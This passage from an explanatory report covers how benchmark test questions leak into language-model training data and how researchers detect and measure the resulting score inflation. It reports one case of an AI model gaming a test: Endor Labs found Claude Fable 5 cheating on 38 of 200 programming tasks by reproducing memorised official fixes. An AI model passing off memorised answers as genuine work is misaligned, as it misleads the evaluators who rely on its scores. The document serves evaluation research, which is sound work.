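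| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

For the 774-million-parameter model, including four copies of each test question in the training data added almost 16 points to the score. Bordt and colleagues infer that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, even though 10,000 questions would make up only 0.003% of the training tokens. In their preliminary runs, single copies often changed the score by one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

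Overlap raises scores less when a model trains on more data. In the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but made no significant difference after training on 15 times that amount. Many current models train on far more than the Chinchilla amount. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, about 42 times the Chinchilla amount.

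To find out why, the team added the questions only during a short, early part of training. After then training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of other text, the smallest model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. This forgetting depended on fresh data, since the model kept some of its advantage when it instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

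The team then tested a larger model by adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B. Its scores rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase had disappeared. The scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy no longer differed significantly from those of the original model, while about 2 points of the increase remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

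Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step. If γ*ᵢ* is the learning rate at step *i* and λ is the weight-decay setting, the fraction of an update from step *s* that directly remains at step *t* is

(1 − λγ*ₛ₊₁*) × (1 − λγ*ₛ₊₂*) × … × (1 − λγ*ₜ*)

In the team's experiments, models forgot test questions faster than this fraction fell. By this measure, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10%. The Llama 3 estimate assumes a weight decay of 0.1, and the team could not test either estimate by retraining the models.

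Given these results, it matters when in training a model sees a test item. One copy in web-crawl data used early in training may have no effect by the end, but a model has little further training in which to forget a question from mid-training or post-training data. Fine-tuning on reworded copies has also raised scores. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, questions spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, stronger than questions concentrated near the end, so repeated copies in a pre-training corpus can matter too. Kocyigit and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled study of contamination in machine translation, where a model produces text instead of choosing an answer.

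### Removing the matches and retraining

Kim and colleagues retrained models after removing overlap that was already in a corpus. They searched the 630 million documents of their DCLM corpus for 13-word runs from 12 benchmarks and deleted the roughly 820,000 documents (0.13%) that matched. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens each. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for three ways of selecting a fifth of the corpus.

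| Documents selected | Original corpus | Matches removed |
|---|---|---|
| Those with vocabulary closest to the benchmarks | 62.39% | 62.17% |
| A random sample | 58.26% | 58.77% |
| Those chosen by DSIR, an earlier selection method | 59.42% | 59.88% |

The experiment tested whether leaked items explained the advantage of the first selection method. Two of the scores went up and one went down, all by about as much as scores vary between training runs. The advantage fell from 4.1 points to 3.4, so most of it remained.

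The experiment doesn't show that contamination is harmless in general. Only 161 of the 36,934 test items (0.44%) used for these scores matched DCLM. Even if the models had failed all of those items without the overlap, their score on all the items combined would have fallen by less than half a point. The search also matched only exact runs of words, so reworded copies could have remained in both versions of the corpus.

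### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

When a model's answer looks suspicious, an investigator can search the training data for its wording. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. It searches their full training data, which for OLMo 2 32B is 3.2 billion documents from all training stages.

#### How it finds and ranks matches

The program uses an infini-gram index to find the longest match that begins at each token of the answer. It needs only one search per position because the index is in alphabetical order. In the earlier `banana$` example, the string "anab" doesn't occur, but it would sort between `ana$` and `anana$`. The longest match must be with one of these neighbours, and both begin with "ana". The program runs these searches in parallel and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It also excludes matches that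 split a word or continue past a full stop or line break.

The remaining steps decide what the user sees:

1. The program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match. It keeps the matches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
2. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
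3. It merges overlapping matches, as well as extracts from the same document.
4. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the prompt and answer, giving more weight to rare words.

In a test with 98 conversations, whose answers averaged 458 tokens, finding the matches and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. A human expert who evaluated an early version gave the first document a moderate average relevance score of 1.9 out of 3.

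#### Using it on a benchmark answer

The answer to the Harle Bridge question, "Seven", is too short to trace. An investigator could ask the model to explain its reasoning, then look for matches that contain details of the problem, such as "two of its nine arches in 1903". If a matching document contains the question and answer, the investigator should then find out which training stage it belongs to and how often the question occurs elsewhere. OLMoTrace searches only for text from the model's answer, so the investigator should search for the question separately.

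Liu and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered a problem from AIME 2024. OLMoTrace found one step of the model's working word for word in the post-training data. This step was the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The same calculation occurs in many unrelated problems, so the match doesn't show that the model had trained on the AIME problem.

Even a distinctive match doesn't prove copying. The model may have learned the wording from other documents, or happened to produce the same sentence by combining common phrases. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that matching documents caused an answer. Influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected an output, address that question more directly but require too much computation for trillions of tokens. A lack of matches is also inconclusive, because a model can express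 a memorised solution in different words.

### What a careful claim of inflation needs

Anyone who claims that overlap inflated a score needs an estimate of what the model would have scored without the overlap. The best estimate comes from training the model several times with the matching items and several times without them, to measure random variation.

If that is too expensive, testing another model that has not trained on the matched questions can show whether they are unusually easy. In the first example, the model scored 80% on the 200 matched questions and 60% on the rest, a gap of 20 points. Suppose the comparison model scores 65% and 50%. Its 15-point gap can't come from overlap, which leaves 5 points of the first model's gap to explain. Because the matched questions make up a fifth of the benchmark, the estimated inflation of the overall score is 1 point instead of 4. Several comparison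 models are better than one, because the gap may also depend on how capable a model is.

Other details determine how much weight the estimate can bear:

- whether the model actually trained on the matching documents, at which stage and how many times
- whether those documents contain the answers
- how many items are in the clean and matched groups, and how uncertain the gain is
- whether the investigator chose the match rule before looking at the scores

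An investigator who chooses the overlap threshold by its effect on scores can choose it using half of the items and estimate the gain on the other half. This keeps the same random variation from influencing both the choice and the estimate.

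## Checking when the training data are not published

Most leading companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't search the corpora used to train the most widely used models. They can instead search public text that the developer probably used, read what the developer discloses, or test the model itself.

### Searching the web instead of the corpus

Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, checked six multiple-choice benchmarks without access to any model's training data. They handled each item in four steps:

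1. They combined the question and its correct answer into one passage and left out the wrong options.
2. They searched for the passage with Bing, limiting the dates to the period in which a model's developer had probably collected data.
3. They compared the pages in the results with the passage using METEOR, a measure of shared wording that tolerates small insertions and different word forms. A score above 0.75 counted as a match.
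4. They looked up the address of each matching page in Common Crawl's index. This required 2.5 TB of disk space, while the crawls themselves grew by about 20 TB a month.

The searches cost about $900. The table gives the results for October 2020 to October 2023.

| Benchmark | Items | Found online | On a page in Common Crawl | With the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 1,346 | 618 | 45.8% | 40.6% |
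| MMLU | 13,987 | 4,285 | 29.1% | 24.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 372 | 28.7% | 24.1% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1,690 | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 44 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 54 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The three benchmarks made from exams had the most overlap, and WinoGrande, whose sentences were newly written, had the least. The share of matches with answers may be too high, because every query contained the correct answer and Bing would favour pages that had it. For HellaSwag, a match may just be the wikiHow article that the item came from.

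The last step checks only the page's address. If a quiz site added a question after Common Crawl copied the page, the method could count the question as part of the crawl even though the stored copy doesn't contain it. The method also couldn't search for long reading passages because search engines limit the length of a query.

To check the method, Li and colleagues compared their results with Meta's for Llama 2, using only pages from 2017 to 2020. They flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag, and Meta had flagged 8.4%. For MMLU, the figures were 8.7% and 11%. The totals are close, but the two teams may have flagged different items.

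Balepur and colleagues later adapted the method and found 47% of TruthfulQA on the live web. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.

### What a match on the web implies

A question on the web may never have reached the model. When the Olmo 3 team processed its 104 crawls, only about 15% of documents passed the first set of rules. An English quiz page would probably do better than this average, but a question on a single page could easily drop out. If it is on ten unrelated pages and each has an independent 15% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

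1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%

The number of separate pages with a question is therefore more informative than whether a search finds any.

Developers also keep web pages known to contain benchmarks out of their training data, but benchmarks are copied to new pages faster than the blocklists are updated. MMLU was released with such a blocklist, and Li and colleagues found that it would have prevented only 1.5% of the matches they detected. Blocking the entire site that hosts each listed page would have prevented 21%.

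The developer's crawler may also have visited different pages from Common Crawl's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a crawler called ClaudeBot. It follows robots.txt, a public file that lists the pages a website wants crawlers to avoid, and doesn't open pages that require a login. An outsider can check whether a quiz site currently blocks ClaudeBot. But Anthropic also uses public and private datasets, so text from a blocked site could still be in the training data.

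A question that is missing from the web may still be in the training data. Developers buy or license text, commission exercises and generate synthetic data. Some also train on conversations with users, and anyone who tests a model through a public service sends its developer the questions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* reports that the company generated 2.83 trillion tokens of text in Indian languages for an additional training stage, mostly by translating English web documents. A web search could miss this text, though the company used only a small part of it for the model. A later stage included build logs and records of AI agents working on software, which a search could also miss.

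These errors can cancel out in the total and still distort an estimate of the effect on scores. Suppose a web search finds 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and the developer trained on 60% of those and 10% of the other 700, or 250 in all. The web rate of 30% is close to the true 25%. But if training on a question raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points, the benchmark score is 5 points too high. The score on the 700 "clean" questions is also 2 points too high, so comparing the two scores shows a difference of only 3 points.

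Li and colleagues made comparisons of this kind for 15 models. They tested five of them on C-Eval, where Yi 6B, a model trained on Chinese and English, had the largest gap. It scored 67% on clean questions and 81% on those found online with their answers. Two similar models, Qwen 7B and Baichuan2 7B, had gaps of 7 and 4 points. The questions found online may have been somewhat easier, but that alone probably doesn't explain Yi's 14-point gap, unless Yi was better able to use whatever made them easier. Qwen and Baichuan may also have trained on these questions, in which case their gaps are partly due to contamination too.

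### What developers disclose

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of web text, other datasets and synthetic data, with deduplication and other filtering. Its table of contents lists no section on decontamination, but Anthropic comments on overlap for several individual benchmarks. (The company released a newer version, Fable 5.2, in November.)

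Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the 49 ArXivMath problems from June 2026, the month of the model's knowledge cutoff. The website MathArena compiles these research-level problems each month from the abstracts of new papers. Anthropic warns that the training data may include some of the abstracts and adds, "We have not verified this". Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is just over two problems, so a few abstracts in the training data could account for it.

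Anthropic also deals with leaks during the test itself. One version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, lets the model search the web, where it could find the answers. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the questions and has another model read the transcripts. If the tested model got an answer from such a site, Anthropic marks the answer wrong.

Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation in the answers of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an outside summary of that model's card, the company filtered its corpus but some leakage was inevitable. Anthropic therefore had Claude compare each of the model's software fixes on SWE-bench with the official fix and rate how likely the model was to have memorised the solution.

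Outsiders can try something similar when the official fixes are public. Endor Labs, a security company, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 programming tasks and reported cheating on 38 of them, almost always because the model had memorised the original project's fix. Without the training data, outsiders have to infer memorisation from the model's behaviour. If the model's answer repeats a distinctive comment or an odd variable name from the official fix, that is good evidence of memorisation. A matching one-line correction is weaker evidence, because it may be the only sensible solution.

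OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an even shorter general description. It states that the model trained on "diverse datasets", which the company filtered, partly to reduce personal information. OpenAI has also published the summary that EU law requires. In January, researchers had been unable to find one for any of its models. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modified version of an earlier one. This rules out an earlier model's training as a hidden source of overlap with test data, but the EU form has no field for benchmark checks.

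According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI built an internal version of ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software, from security flaws dating from June to August 2026. This avoids old material instead of searching for it, but works only if the model's training data end before those flaws became public. Outsiders also need enough detail to judge a test like this. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card gives "barely any details" about another internal test, on hallucination, and omits even the number of items.

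NVIDIA reports filtering its software training data against SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and it has released training datasets that others can search. But the larger of its two new models started from an older model and was then trained on the outputs of a third, so a search of the new data alone would miss any test data that those other models had memorised.

| Developer's statement | What a reader can check | What the reader has to trust |
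|---|---|---|
| Anthropic may have trained on June's ArXivMath abstracts | The score on problems from later months | Whether the abstracts were in the data |
| Anthropic blocked websites that discuss Humanity's Last Exam | The published list of blocked sites | The review of the transcripts |
| OpenAI used recent security flaws | Little, since the test is internal | The choice of flaws and the end date of the training data |
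| NVIDIA filtered its data against SWE-bench | The datasets it has released | That it trained on those files |

### Tests of the model itself

The simplest test is to compare a model's scores on old and new questions. MathArena's monthly problems make this possible for any model, and GSM1k provides new school maths problems to compare with those in GSM8K. The two sets match on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how many people solve each problem. A much lower score on the new set suggests that the old score is inflated, whatever form the leak took. However, the new questions may be slightly harder, and a model trained on GSM8K without benefiting from it would show no gap.

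Testers can also ask the model to recite the benchmark. In one version, the tester hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject rarely helps a model produce the exact wording of a wrong option, so an exact match suggests that the model was trained on the item. A failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question.

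#### Order-permutation tests

Braun considers a test by Oren and colleagues the most statistically careful of those that don't need the corpus. It relies on the fact that the order of a benchmark's items is usually arbitrary. The tester puts the items together in their published order, calculates how probable the model finds the whole text, and repeats this with shuffled versions. A model that has never trained on the file has no reason to prefer the published order. The p-value is

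p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 99 shuffled orders, p is 0.01. The test detects a benchmark file only if the training data included the complete file in its original order and layout. It also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services don't provide.

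#### Likelihood-based membership tests

Membership tests try to determine whether a model trained on a particular text, usually by checking whether it finds the text unusually predictable. One version, Min-K%, looks only at the least predictable tokens:

score = average of log *p*(token | preceding text) over the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probability

An unfamiliar text usually has a few surprising words, and training on it should make them less surprising.

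In practice, these tests barely work for single texts. Braun cites a study by Duan and colleagues of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. The tests could hardly distinguish texts in the Pile's training set from texts in its test set. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the corpus, on which the models were trained for about one pass, and to near-duplicates that make the two sets harder to tell apart.

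Some published results look much better because the comparison texts are newer than the training data. Das and colleagues showed that a program can then tell the two sets of texts apart by topic and style, without using the model.

A test that is barely better than guessing on single texts can still be useful when its scores are averaged over many. Suppose it gives a text from the training data a higher score than a new one 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the averages for 1,000 benchmark items and 1,000 new items would differ by about 2.4 standard errors. But a slight difference in wording between the two sets could produce a similar gap, so the new items have to resemble the benchmark very closely.

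#### Adding examples from the same benchmark

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) puts other items from a benchmark before a question and measures whether the model becomes more confident in the question's text. These examples usually raise confidence when the dataset is unfamiliar, but if the model has memorised the dataset, they add little and can disrupt its recall. The method gives a result for a whole dataset, not single items. A model trained only on similar exercises might get a similar result to one trained on the test set.

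#### Probing the model's internal state

In the newest of these tests, Braun trained a simple classifier to separate possibly leaked items from items that the model had not trained on. The classifier uses the residual stream, the list of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. Training on a text might change these numbers in a detectable way even when the model's output gives no sign of it. The classifier uses only the numbers from before the model has processed the answer, because otherwise it could be detecting that the model knows the answer, which either contamination or real ability could explain.

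The classifier also picks up ordinary differences between the two sets of texts, so Braun estimated how much these contributed and subtracted it. The method worked in simulations, but on real models it found nothing significant, even in those that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. The only result that had seemed significant went from a p-value of 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction. It is still unclear whether models have an internal signal of familiarity. The test also requires the model's weights, so outsiders couldn't run it on a closed model.

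### Letting outsiders query a private corpus

A developer could let others check what its corpus contains without publishing it, for example by releasing a Bloom filter, as Marone and Van Durme did for the Pile. Anyone could then check the filter for a benchmark's test data, even if the benchmark came out after the model.

How much text someone could recover from such a filter depends on its design. If it contains every 50-character string in the corpus, someone who knows 49 characters of a passage can try each possible next character, keep the one that matches and repeat. A strided filter stores only separate chunks, so they would have to guess 50 new characters correctly at once.

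Another option works when the benchmark is secret too. The benchmark's owner converts every 13-word run in the questions into a hash and sends the developer only the hashes. The developer applies the same function to its corpus and reports which hashes match. It can read only the matching text, which it already had. The owner can add hashes of well-known Wikipedia sentences to check that the search works, but a dishonest developer can see which matches come from Wikipedia and report only those.

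An independent auditor would solve that problem by running the search on the developer's own machines, provided the auditor gets the right files. If the developer recorded a hash of every file at the time of training, the auditor could later confirm that the files haven't changed. The auditor could then publish only the number of matching items for each benchmark.

Developers mainly object to disclosure on commercial and legal grounds. Anthropic calls its data mix proprietary, and xAI has argued in court that information about its data is a trade secret. Copyright suits probably also discourage disclosure, and a public filter would let any publisher test for its own books or articles. These are stronger reasons to withhold a corpus than to withhold a count of matching test questions, which reveals almost nothing about where the data came from.

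No leading developer of closed models appears to offer the public a filter or a search service for its training data. Outside testers more often get access to the model than to the data. Anthropic, for example, describes giving external evaluators versions of a model with and without training to avoid harmful answers. The European Commission can now evaluate models under the AI Act, but that doesn't give outside researchers access to the data.

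The closest precedent is a copyright case. After the New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers and experts search its training data for the newspaper's articles, on machines that OpenAI provided. The same arrangement would work for benchmark questions.
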